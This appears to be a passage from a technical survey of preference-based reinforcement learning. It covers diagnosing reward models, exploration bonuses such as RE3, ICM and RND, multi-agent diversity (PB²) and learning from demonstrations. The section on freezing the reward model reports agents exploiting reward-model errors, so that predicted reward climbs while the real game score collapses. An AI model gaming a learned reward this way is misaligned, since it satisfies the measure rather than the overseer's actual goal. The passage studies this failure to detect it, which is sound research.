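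With scripted comparisons, the relation between learned reward and game score was reasonably close to a straight line in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. In Qbert, where the player hops across tiles to change their colour, the reward learned from human comparisons didn't distinguish between one and two newly covered tiles over 25 steps, but it agreed well with the score over 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model trained on scripted comparisons succeeded, while the one trained on human comparisons failed.

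Errors over 25 steps show that the model puts the reward at slightly the wrong moment, which an agent can sometimes exploit. Errors over 1,000 steps show that it ranks whole stretches of play wrongly. Some error in the size of the predicted reward is normal, because a clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100.

These plots come from successful runs (the best of three seeds for the scripted teacher), so they show roughly what a working reward model looks like. In a stalled run, nearly all the points would have a true reward of zero, so they wouldn't form a line to judge.

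### Freezing the reward model

If the predicted reward of saved episodes rises while the true reward stays flat or falls, the agent is probably exploiting errors in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues produced this failure on purpose by freezing the reward model from their best run on each game and training a new agent on it from scratch, again with pixels as input to both networks.

The new agents, trained with a finished and frozen reward model, never did significantly better than the original ones, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward climbed during training while the game score collapsed. During ordinary training, the teacher sees the exploiting behaviour once it becomes common and marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen models, although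 the score sometimes dipped for a while as predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. A short dip in score is therefore not a reason to stop a run that is still receiving comparisons.

The same experiment also tests a stalled run, and it has three main outcomes. If a new agent can't raise the frozen predicted reward, the policy learner is failing or the reward is flat. If predicted and true reward rise together, the reward model is fine and the old agent was probably stuck in behaviour it learned early in training. If only predicted reward rises, either the model has exploitable errors or it has correctly learned from labels that reward the wrong thing. A few fresh comparisons distinguish the last two cases. If the teacher dislikes the new agent's behaviour, the model has an error, but if the teacher likes it, the teacher wants something other than the true reward.

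### Wrong labels

Showing some pairs twice, with the clips swapped, is enough to estimate how often a teacher makes mistakes. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other, the two answers conflict with probability $2e(1-e)$. The 5% to 10% error rates that Ibarz and colleagues measured would therefore cause conflicts on 9.5% to 18% of repeated pairs. Pairs that are hard to judge raise the conflict rate, so some of the repeated pairs should have an obvious winner. Errors at these rates are unlikely to explain a stall unless informative pairs are rare, as they are in Montezuma's Revenge.

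A different loss can limit the damage from wrong labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes its comparisons from a vision-language model, cites earlier work in which mean absolute error handled noisy labels better than cross-entropy. Suppose the reward model is 99% sure that the first clip is better, but the second is wrongly labeled as better. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the difference in summed rewards is 0.99, while the slope of the absolute error is only 0.0099, so the wrong label barely changes the model. The drawback is that a correct label also barely changes a model that is confidently wrong.

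Repeating pairs can't identify a teacher who answers consistently but wants the wrong thing, like the teachers who punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge. The best check for this is to train one reward model on the person's answers and another on a scripted teacher's answers for the stand-in task, then compare their predictions.

### Repairing the reward model's vision

When the tests suggest that the reward model is processing images poorly, one remedy needs no extra comparisons. The replay buffer contains far more images than the teacher ever sees, and a network can learn from them by predicting what happens next. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) adds a method based on this idea, called REED, to *PEBBLE*.

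The reward model first encodes the observation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ separately and merges them into one vector, $z_t$. A simple linear layer $g$ then predicts the encoding of the next observation:

$$z_t = f_{sa}\big(f_s(s_t), f_a(a_t)\big), \qquad g(z_t) \approx f_s(s_{t+1})$$

Training compares the prediction with the encoding of the actual next observation. In the "distillation" version, the loss is the negative cosine similarity between the two, after further small layers. In the "contrastive" version, the network must pick the true next observation from the others in the batch. A second linear layer turns the same vector $z_t$ into a reward, and only this part of the training uses the teacher's comparisons. Before each round of those comparisons, the encoder trains on every transition in the replay buffer. For the walking task, the buffer holds up to 500,000 steps, while a teacher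 who compares 50 pairs of 50-step clips labels at most 5,000.

The image experiments used frames of 50 by 50 pixels, a perfect scripted teacher and ten runs per setting. The paper describes image encoders for the reward model but not for the policy, and it lists the same policy network for images and state vectors. This suggests that the policy still received state vectors, so these results probably aren't end to end from pixels. If so, they isolate how well the reward model learns from images.

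The table shows each agent's return as a share of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. The first three tasks used 500 comparisons and the last two used 10,000. The REED results are for its contrastive version.

| Task | *PEBBLE*, state vectors | *PEBBLE*, images | REED, state vectors | REED, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
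| Four-legged walk | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah run | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Button press | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Sweep into hole | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

In the first two columns, the same method with the same number of comparisons does much worse on images, which is the sign of a vision failure. REED recovers a large part of the loss on the walking tasks and little of it on the other three. On the four-legged walk, it reached 0.53 from images with 50 comparisons, while *PEBBLE* reached 0.23 with 500. On four more manipulation tasks, REED's gains ranged from a small one on closing a drawer, where *PEBBLE* already scored around 0.9, to a rise from 0.22 to 0.48 on opening a window with 10,000 comparisons.

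Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether any extra training on unlabelled images would be enough. They replaced next-state prediction with a task that matches each image to an altered copy of itself. On the two-legged walk with 50 comparisons, this didn't help (0.06 with and without it), while the two versions of REED reached 0.18 and 0.28. With 1,000 comparisons, image matching reached 0.46, against 0.11 for *PEBBLE* and 0.61 to 0.68 for REED. They conclude that the benefit depends on learning how the environment changes. This fits the results on the walking tasks better than those on the cheetah, where image matching did about as well on average as the distillation version of REED.

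REED can't supply behaviour that the agent never produced. Its encoder trains on the replay buffer, so if the agent in Montezuma's Revenge never leaves the first platform, the encoder learns how the player and the skull move but gets no examples of the key disappearing. It may learn to leave the key out of its encoding, since an object that appears in every frame doesn't help to pick out the right next frame. Metcalf and colleagues report a related limitation: when the buffer contains many near-identical transitions, the encoder overfits to the prediction task. With state vectors on the manipulation tasks, the distillation version often collapsed, giving every state the same encoding. Better features can still help exploration indirectly by letting a few informative comparisons apply to more images, but only if the agent's behaviour has already made such comparisons possible.

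SURF, a 2022 extension of *PEBBLE*, has the same dependence. It alters the labelled clips to get more training examples and uses the reward model to label further pairs. This second technique, pseudo-labelling, normally keeps only confident predictions. In tests by Metcalf and colleagues, where both networks took state vectors as input, SURF raised the score on the two-legged walk from 0.21 to 0.47 with 50 comparisons but lowered it on the cheetah from 0.86 to 0.56 with 500. A reward model trained only on ties gives every pair even odds, so it has no confident predictions to add, while one whose confident predictions are wrong adds those errors to the training set.

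### Encoders trained on other images

Another option is to start from a pretrained encoder. The pixel model in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* fine-tunes its entire pretrained encoder on the comparisons at a reduced learning rate. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) builds the reward model for its real robots on a vision-language model with four billion parameters, freezes the part that processes images, and trains the rest. The image-based version of *Residual Reward Models* instead has no separate encoder, and gives the reward model features from an encoder that trains together with the agent. This saves computation, but it makes the reward model's features depend on a policy that may be learning nothing, and Ibarz and colleagues found that sharing weights destabilised their training.

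General-purpose features may also miss the details of a task. One simple reward is the similarity between an image and a sentence describing the goal, as measured by a model trained on captioned pictures. *Preference VLM* (2025) plotted this reward over an expert's attempt at a manipulation task. The reward followed the expert's progress only roughly, and the paper concludes that such models need fine-tuning on human feedback. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) similarly uses a pretrained model to label pairs of clips, which saves the teacher work, and corrects the model with the teacher's answers on selected pairs.

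In a simulator, it is easy to check whether an encoder captures the information a task requires. A linear layer trained on the encoder's output should be able to predict quantities in the state vector, such as the distance between the gripper and the object. If it can't predict that distance, the reward model's final layers will have difficulty using it too.

### Measuring the quality of a reward model

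A single number for a reward model's quality would simplify many of these tests. The best-known candidate is the EPIC distance ("equivalent-policy invariant comparison"), which Gleave and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It compares two reward functions without training a policy on either.

The difficulty is that very different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. Scale and offset are two examples. A third is shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Whatever the agent gains by moving to a state with a high $\Phi$, it pays back on leaving. EPIC first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

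$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average runs over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$ drawn independently from chosen distributions. EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards, which ignores scale and offset, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

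The result depends on the states used to compute it. Suppose the true reward is −1 for a death, +1 for taking the key and 0 otherwise. The reward model correctly gives −1 for a death but wrongly gives −1 for the key too. In 100 steps by a stalled agent, with ten deaths and no keys, the two rewards are identical, so their correlation is 1. In 100 steps with ten deaths and ten keys, the correlation is 0. Without the shaping step, the distance for this reward model is 0 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. If the stalled agent also never dies, its true reward is constant and the correlation is undefined.

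Gleave and colleagues found EPIC robust to the choice of states in a simulated maze. The distances were similar whether the states came from a random policy, an expert or a mixture, and low distances predicted high returns. Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that EPIC failed to predict returns for the learned reward models they tested. Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, it evaluates a model on impossible transitions, such as a jump between two distant places, that were not in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, DARD, accounts for the environment's dynamics and predicted returns better, but it stays close to the sampled states and so depends more on which ones the researcher picks. A reward model that scores single observations, like the one for Atari, avoids the impossible transitions, but the comparison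 still depends on the choice of states.

Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Skalse and colleagues (2023) propose *STARC*, a family of distances that tracked the worst-case loss from using the wrong reward more closely than EPIC or DARD. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) argues that the most accurate of these distances require value functions, which can take nearly as much computation as a policy. It also notes that EPIC assumes data with high coverage of the possible transitions, which a stalled agent can't provide.

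For a stalled run, any of these measures should therefore use two sets of states, one from the agent's own recent behaviour and one from staged or demonstrated attempts that include success. A reward model that does well on the first set and badly on the second has learned what it could from its clips and needs different clips.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
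|---|---|---|
| Nearly all pairs are ties, and the clips look alike | Poor coverage | Add staged clips of later stages and retrain a copy of the reward model |
| Loss on decided training pairs stays near 0.693 | Vision failure or random labels | Give only the reward model the state vector; repeat some pairs |
| Low loss on training pairs, high on held-out pairs | Too few comparisons for the image encoder | Add next-state prediction or a pretrained encoder |
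| Reward model is accurate, but predicted reward of saved episodes doesn't rise | Weak policy learner or overly easy comparisons | Train on a frequent true reward from the same images |
| Predicted reward rises, true reward stays flat or falls | Exploitation or a teacher with a different goal | Ask for fresh comparisons of the latest clips |
| Repeated pairs with an obvious winner often conflict | Noisy labels | Compare with a scripted teacher on the stand-in task |
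| Reward model is accurate on the agent's clips and wrong on staged successes | Poor coverage | Start some episodes near success and see whether the agent improves |

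## Finding varied behaviour without using the comparisons

If the tests indicate poor coverage, the agent needs more varied behaviour, but at the start of a run it has no labels to guide it. The usual remedy is unsupervised pre-training, in which the agent ignores the task and is trained with an intrinsic reward computed from its own experience, most often for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The teacher's first clips then show varied behaviour instead of twitching.

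### How PEBBLE explores before the first comparison

*PEBBLE*, the off-policy method that relabels its replay buffer, also made this first phase popular. Its exploration goal is to maximise the entropy of the states that the agent visits:

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

Here $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. State entropy is low if the agent spends its time in a few similar states and high if it visits a wide range of states. A robot that only twitches on the floor has low state entropy, even if its policy entropy is high.

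Nobody knows $p(s)$, but the distances between visited states give an estimate. Suppose the agent has visited $N$ states, each described by $q$ numbers, and the $k$-th nearest neighbour of state $s_i$ is at distance $d_i$. A ball of radius $d_i$ around $s_i$ then contains about $k$ of the $N$ states. Its volume is $c_q d_i^q$, where $c_q$ is a constant, so the density is roughly $k/(N c_q d_i^q)$ and

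$$-\log p(s_i) \approx q \log d_i + \log\frac{N c_q}{k}$$

The second term is the same for every state. Raising the average of $\log d_i$ therefore raises the estimated entropy, and Lee and colleagues use exactly this quantity as the intrinsic reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$. The whole procedure has four steps:

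1. The agent acts for 10,000 steps, which is ten episodes in DeepMind Control, and stores every step in the replay buffer.
2. For each state, the system finds the $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the states in the buffer, takes the logarithm of the distance, and divides by a running estimate of the standard deviation.
3. Soft Actor-Critic trains the policy to collect this reward.
4. The teacher compares the first clips, the reward model trains on the answers, and its predictions replace all the novelty rewards in the buffer. From then on the agent trains on the predicted reward alone.

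To see what the formula rewards, suppose a state is a single number, such as a robot's position along a track, and the agent has visited positions 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10.

| Position | Distance to nearest | Reward with $k=1$ | Distance to second nearest | Reward with $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.79 | 8 | 2.08 |

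The isolated position has the highest reward in both cases. If the agent also visits position 9, the reward at position 10 drops from 1.79 to 0 with $k=1$, but only from 2.08 to 1.79 with $k=2$. Consecutive steps are nearly always close together, so a larger $k$ keeps the reward for a distant place high for a few more visits.

The formula also depends on units. If a state vector includes a position that varies by 1 and a joint speed that varies by 20, the speed dominates the distance, and the agent can get a high novelty score by moving its joints erratically.

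Lee and colleagues tested the effect of pre-training on the four-legged walking task, with 1,400 scripted comparisons and ten runs. Adding pre-training to relabelling made the agent learn faster and raised its final performance. The paper shows this in learning curves but doesn't give figures for the size of the effect. Pre-training also helped the updated version of the 2017 method on the two-legged and four-legged walking tasks.

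Neither network took pixels as input in these tests. A scripted teacher can easily rank two clips of twitching, but people find such clips hard to judge, so the benefit might be larger with human teachers.

### Measuring the distance between images

The nearest-neighbour reward doesn't carry over to raw images, because the distance between two images mostly reflects moving scenery. Instead, an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and the system measures distances between these lists. Before the first comparison there is no reward to train the encoder, so its features have to come from another source.

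The simplest answer is not to train it. Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, introduced RE3, which uses a convolutional network with random weights that never change. Such a network still responds to similar images in similar ways. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the nearest neighbours that it found among images resembled the neighbours by true physical state. The intrinsic reward is

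$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log\left( \lVert y_t - y_t^{(k)} \rVert + 1 \right)$$

where $y_t$ is the encoding. The added 1 matters when an image recurs exactly, since the logarithm of a zero distance would be minus infinity. The buffer stores each encoding next to its image, so the system encodes every image only once.

RE3 worked well on DeepMind Control with image inputs. On a version of the cheetah task that rarely gives reward, an agent with RE3 reached an average return of 602, while the same agent without it failed. The RE3 agent also learned faster than agents whose encoders kept training during the run. Seo and colleagues attribute this to stability, because when an encoder changes, the distance between two old images changes too. The random encoder also beat one trained on ImageNet, perhaps because photographs look unlike these simulations. Varying $k$ from 1 to 9 made little difference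 on the hopping task.

Seo and colleagues also used RE3 for pre-training alone. After 500,000 steps without any task reward, the hopper had visited a wider range of true physical states than hoppers pre-trained with learned encoders, and it then learned two hopping tasks faster (in three runs each). In all of these experiments, the policy took pixels as input and learned the task from the true reward, with no reward model or teacher. Seo and colleagues expect that fixed pretrained encoders could do better in more complex scenes, and such encoders are worth trying with a real camera.

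The other main approach learns the encoder during exploration. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduced APT ("active pre-training"), which maximises the same kind of entropy in a learned encoding. After long pre-training and further training on the true score, its agent reached human-level performance on 12 Atari games. Seo and colleagues note that APT's published results on DeepMind Control used five million pre-training steps, ten times as many as their own.

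Both are far more than the 10,000 steps that *PEBBLE* uses with state vectors, so that setting is probably too short for a pixel-based run. Because the tasks and measures differ, this doesn't prove that images need 50 times as much exploration.

Even with a perfect encoder, an agent can have high state entropy and still miss an important state. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a high-entropy policy may visit some states with vanishing probability. For example, an agent that divides its time evenly among 1,000 states has an entropy of $\log 1{,}000 = 6.908$. If it never visits the one state that holds a key it needs, and divides its time evenly among the other 999, its entropy is still 6.907.

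### How much pre-training helps from pixels

*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for pre-training methods. It has twelve tasks on three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm that has to reach a target. Each agent explores for up to two million steps without reward, then trains on a task's true reward for 100,000 steps. The benchmark compares the agent's score with that of an agent trained on the true reward for two million steps. Laskin and colleagues tested eight methods with ten random seeds each, on state vectors and on pixels.

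None of the methods solved the benchmark, and the best reached 40% to 70% of the reference score. Most lost 20% to 50% of their performance when they learned from pixels instead of state vectors, with the largest losses on the four-legged robot and the arm. An agent with no pre-training was competitive with most of the methods when it learned from state vectors but did worse from pixels, which suggests that much of the benefit of pre-training came from a better image encoder.

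More exploration didn't reliably help either. In nine of the 18 combinations of method type, body and input, a longer pre-training phase left performance unchanged or made it worse.

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) used the exploratory data much more effectively by training a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's encoded observations will change with its actions. The agent can then practise on predicted sequences instead of real ones. The table gives average benchmark scores, all from pixels, as a percentage of the reference.

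| Agent | Pre-training | World model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7 |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.2 |
| Disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0 |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6 |
| Rajeswar and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 93.6 |

Pre-training alone adds 21 points and a world model alone adds 11, but the two together add 59. Rajeswar and colleagues explain that pre-training adds so little without a world model because the agent learns its policy, value estimate and encoder for an intrinsic reward that is removed when the task begins. A world model describes how the environment works, which stays the same when the task begins.

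This makes a world model attractive for learning from comparisons, where the predicted reward changes after every round. However, the benchmark only measures how fast an agent learns from a true reward, and Laskin and colleagues did not measure the diversity of the collected data. A preference-based run first needs clips that a teacher can tell apart, so the most direct test of a pre-training method is whether it reduces the share of ties in the first round of comparisons.

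### Other rewards for novelty, and the noisy television

Researchers have also tried several ways to recognise something new that don't rely on distance to a neighbour, and each can mislead the agent in a different way.

The oldest method is to count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. The agent earns a bonus such as $1/N(s,a)$, where $N(s,a)$ is the count for action $a$ in state $s$. This works in a small maze, but with images almost every frame differs from all earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so the counts stay near 1 and even familiar scenes are treated as new. Methods for images therefore use pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar a frame is from a model of the frames seen so far.

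ICM, the "intrinsic curiosity module", trains a network $g$ to predict the next encoding $z_{t+1}$ from the current encoding and action, and rewards the agent with the squared error of the prediction. This encourages the agent to go to places it has rarely visited, because they are hard to predict. But it also encourages the agent to seek out anything random. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, because an agent that finds a television showing static can stay there and keep earning reward.

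Random network distillation (RND) trains a network to reproduce the output of a fixed network with random weights, rather than to predict the future. The error is large on unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar. Because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, a random choice between two familiar images causes no lasting error. Television static can still keep the error high because each frame is new, and Laskin and colleagues list RND among the methods vulnerable to this problem.

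Disagreement replaces ICM's single predictor with several (Laskin and colleagues used five) and rewards the variance of their predictions. The predictions differ in unexplored places because the predictors haven't been trained on data from there. If the agent keeps returning to a television showing unpredictable images, the predictors should all eventually predict the same average image, and the bonus fades.

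Suppose, for example, that a lamp near the robot is on or off at random at each step, and the encoding records this as 1 or 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25, so ICM keeps giving a reward of 0.25 at every step. If each of the disagreeing predictors learns from its own 100 observations of the lamp, the variance between their predictions is $0.25/100$, or 0.0025, which is 1% of ICM's reward.

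The last two columns of this table compare the lamp with a screen full of static. Their entries follow from the formulas, assuming the encoder preserves the static in detail.

| Bonus | What it pays per step | Random lamp | Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | $1/N(s,a)$ | Fades | Stays high |
| Neighbour distance | $\log(\lVert z_t - z_t^{(k)} \rVert + 1)$ | Fades | Stays high |
| Prediction error (ICM) | $\lVert g(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$ | Stays at 0.25 | Stays high |
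| Random network distillation | $\lVert g(z_t) - \tilde f(z_t) \rVert^2$, with $\tilde f$ fixed and random | Fades | Can stay high |
| Disagreement | Variance of $g_1(z_t,a_t), \dots, g_n(z_t,a_t)$ | Fades | Fades slowly |

Shadows, reflections, a flickering light or people walking past a robot's camera could distract the agent just as a television could. One defence is an encoder that discards such details. The version of ICM in *URLB* also trains a network to predict the agent's action from two successive encodings, which doesn't reward the encoder for keeping anything that the agent can't influence. This wouldn't help if the agent could control the television. Seo and colleagues found that using several random encoders instead of one made RE3 more robust to random noise in the images. When the background changed colour at random, comparing raw pixels matched images with similar backgrounds,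 while comparing the outputs of the set of encoders could match images with similar poses.

ICM was the best of the eight methods on the pixel version of *URLB*, but this doesn't show that it would work well with a real camera. The benchmark's images show simulated bodies in plain surroundings, with nothing unpredictable in view, such as a television.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the underlying mistake as a confusion of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance, which more data can cure. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which no amount of data will remove. They recommend paying the agent for information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces its uncertainty about the parameters $\theta$ of the environment:

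$$\text{IG} = \mathcal{H}\left[p(\theta \mid \text{before the observation})\right] - \mathcal{H}\left[p(\theta \mid \text{after the observation})\right]$$

If the agent starts with no idea how often the lamp is on, it gains 0.19 units of information on average from its first look. After 100 looks, half of them with the lamp on, it gains only about 0.005 from another. It still can't predict whether the lamp will be on at the next look, but it has almost nothing left to learn about how often the lamp is on.

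Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus based on information gain converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment. A bonus that never fades wastes time and permanently changes the reward, which can pull the final policy away from the task. Information gain can't be computed exactly for neural networks, so practical versions approximate it, for example with the disagreement of an ensemble. *PEBBLE* avoids the permanent bias more simply by dropping its bonus when the comparisons begin, though a noisy television could still ruin its first batch of clips.

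### New to the agent, irrelevant to the teacher

Even a perfect measure of novelty contains no information about the task. Whether this matters depends on how much of the scene must be right before the teacher sees a difference. Suppose a robot's table holds six objects, each of which can be in ten places, and pre-training covers all million arrangements evenly. The teacher wants certain objects in certain places and sees no value in partial success. The earlier formula $2p(1-p)$ then gives the share of informative pairs.

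| Objects that must be in place | Share of clips that qualify | Share of informative pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

Task-blind exploration works very well when the task involves only one of the six objects, since the other five hardly matter, but it is nearly useless when the task involves all six. It is much more likely to help if the teacher also rewards partial success, because clips with two objects in place are much more common than clips with six.

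Real exploration is also less even than this. The agent's own body is usually the easiest source of novelty, because an arm can take up thousands of poses without touching anything, while an object moves only when something pushes it. The experiments of Rajeswar and colleagues are consistent with this. Pre-training for novelty worked best on the walker and the four-legged robot, where almost any movement changes the reward. Random actions and methods that learn a set of distinct skills worked better on the arm, which had to find a particular target. They suggest that a policy trained for novelty keeps driving the arm far from its starting point and past the target. Their agent therefore discards the pre-trained policy on the arm tasks and keeps only the world model.

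The same approach makes sense when the clips come from pre-training. The exploratory policy is no longer needed once its experience is in the replay buffer, and if it overshoots everything the teacher cares about, a new policy may learn faster. Exploring without regard to the task is also a safety problem on a real robot. Laskin and colleagues warn that unsupervised robots could harm themselves or their surroundings, and exploration that rewards new states can reward breaking an object.

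A bonus can also stay on while the agent learns the task. RE3 adds it to the task reward with a weight that decays over time:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r_t + \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

With a decay rate $\rho$ of 0.00001, one of the values that Seo and colleagues tried, the weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 100,000 steps. This schedule is suitable only if the task reward is informative by then. In a preference-based run where most early pairs are ties, the bonus would fade before the reward model had learned a useful reward, so it would be safer to reduce the weight only as the share of ties falls. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses several of these novelty bonuses as baselines for a bonus based on the reward model's uncertainty.

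### Keeping several agents different from each other

Pre-training improves the first batch of clips, but behaviour narrows again once the policy starts to follow the predicted reward. *PB²*, which performed well when the teacher answered close comparisons at random, is designed to prevent this by training three agents at once with a shared reward model. The teacher compares clips across the group.

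One agent, the anchor, maximises the predicted reward and nothing else. The other two also earn a bonus for being recognisable. A network called the discriminator looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(i \mid s)$ that agent $i$ produced it, and agent $i$ maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

If the discriminator can't tell the three agents apart, $q$ is one third and the logarithm is −1.10. The logarithm rises to −0.11 if the discriminator is 90% sure. With the weight $\lambda = 0.25$ that Driss and colleagues used for locomotion, this increase adds about 0.25 to the bonus per step, before the method rescales it.

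Three rules keep the variety relevant to the task:

- An agent earns the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, so it can't simply wander off.
- After each update of the reward model, the bonus is zero for about 5,000 steps, which gives the agents time to adapt to the new reward.
- After each round of comparisons, the other two agents start again from a copy of the anchor's networks.

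The method starts with the same kind of entropy-based pre-training as *PEBBLE*, for 9,000 steps in the locomotion tasks.

The results with very few comparisons are mixed. In a maze with 20 comparisons, the method reached an average return of 146, against 111 for QPA, the strongest single-agent method among those the paper tested, and 98 for *PEBBLE*. With only eight comparisons, it had the lowest average return of the five methods tested, at 19 against 31 for QPA and 33 for *PEBBLE*. Each figure is an average over five runs that varied widely, so the small differences mean little. All the networks took state vectors as input, and the teacher was a script.

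One control experiment shows that the bonus matters more than the number of agents. Driss and colleagues trained a group in which each agent had its own reward model and no bonus. The reward models soon became very similar, the agents behaved alike, and the group did about as well as QPA alone on the locomotion tasks. On the two-legged walking task, a bonus weight of 0.25 worked best, while weights of 0 and 1 did worse. Groups of three or four agents did better than groups of two, but adding a fifth did not help.

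*PB²* takes more account of the task than a pure novelty bonus does, but only once the reward model has learned something. If every early comparison is a tie and the predicted reward is flat, the 90% rule excludes no agents, and they vary in whatever way makes them easiest for the discriminator to tell apart. Copying the anchor's networks could then limit the group's exploration, because two agents that were starting to leave the first platform in Montezuma's Revenge would return to the anchor's behaviour after each round.

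The 90% rule also needs care because a learned reward has an arbitrary offset. If the anchor's predicted return is −100, 90% of it is −90, so the other agents have to do better than the anchor to earn the bonus. Adding a constant to the predicted reward to make returns positive avoids this.

With images, a discriminator could probably tell agents apart by details that no teacher cares about, such as a slight difference in how a robot holds one leg. Giving it the reward model's encoding might help, since that encoding should come to emphasise what the teacher's answers depend on. A group of three agents also needs three image-based policies and three replay buffers of images, because each agent has its own.

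## Supplying behaviour the agent does not find by itself

Exploring for novelty can fill the first clips with varied behaviour, but an agent that knows nothing about the task may still never complete a long sequence of correct steps. A person usually knows more about the task, and may be able to perform it, write a rough reward for it, or judge behaviour generated by a learned simulator. They can also describe the goal in a sentence and have a vision-language model compare the clips. This reduces the human effort needed for comparisons, but does not directly give the teacher better behaviour to compare.

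### Demonstrations before comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues started each agent from recordings of an expert game tester, who played between three and nine episodes of each Atari game. Their algorithm, DQfD ("deep Q-learning from demonstrations"), combines ordinary deep Q-learning with imitation. The policy and the reward model both took pixels as input. Training went as follows:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone for 20,000 batches and learns to imitate them.
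2. This policy plays the game. The system cuts 500 pairs of clips from its play, and the teacher compares them.
3. In some runs, the system adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from the previous step with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better, without asking the teacher.
4. The reward model trains on all these labels for 50,000 batches.
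5. The policy trains on the demonstrations for another 60,000 batches, this time with predicted rewards.
6. The normal training loop begins and runs for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, with randomly chosen clips for the teacher to compare.

The policy trains on the demonstrations twice because Q-learning needs a reward for every recorded step, and during the first phase the untrained reward model outputs only small random numbers.

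The imitation part of the algorithm adds a loss on the recorded steps. If the expert chose action $a_E$ at observation $o$, and $Q(o,a)$ is the network's estimate of the future reward after action $a$, the loss is

$$J_E = \max_a \big[ Q(o,a) + \ell(a_E, a) \big] - Q(o, a_E)$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other. Suppose the network estimates 0.4 for the expert's action "up" and 0.7 for "left". The largest term is then $0.7 + 1 = 1.7$, and the loss is 1.3. It falls to zero only when the estimate for "up" is at least 1 higher than the estimate for any other action. The demonstrations stay in the replay buffer permanently, so this loss continues to shape the policy throughout training.

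Imitation makes many more of the first comparisons informative. In the earlier example of an event that takes ten correct choices, a random policy gives about one informative pair in the first 500. If imitation makes each choice correct 90% of the time, the event appears in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of clips, and about 227 of the 500 pairs are informative. With twenty choices, about 107 would still be informative. The imitating agent doesn't have to be good, because comparisons are most informative when the clips include both successes and failures.

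### What the demonstrations changed

The table shows average game scores after 50 million steps, with 6,800 scripted comparisons in both preference-based columns.

| Game | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true reward | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | No gain from extra comparisons | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
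| Private Eye | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |

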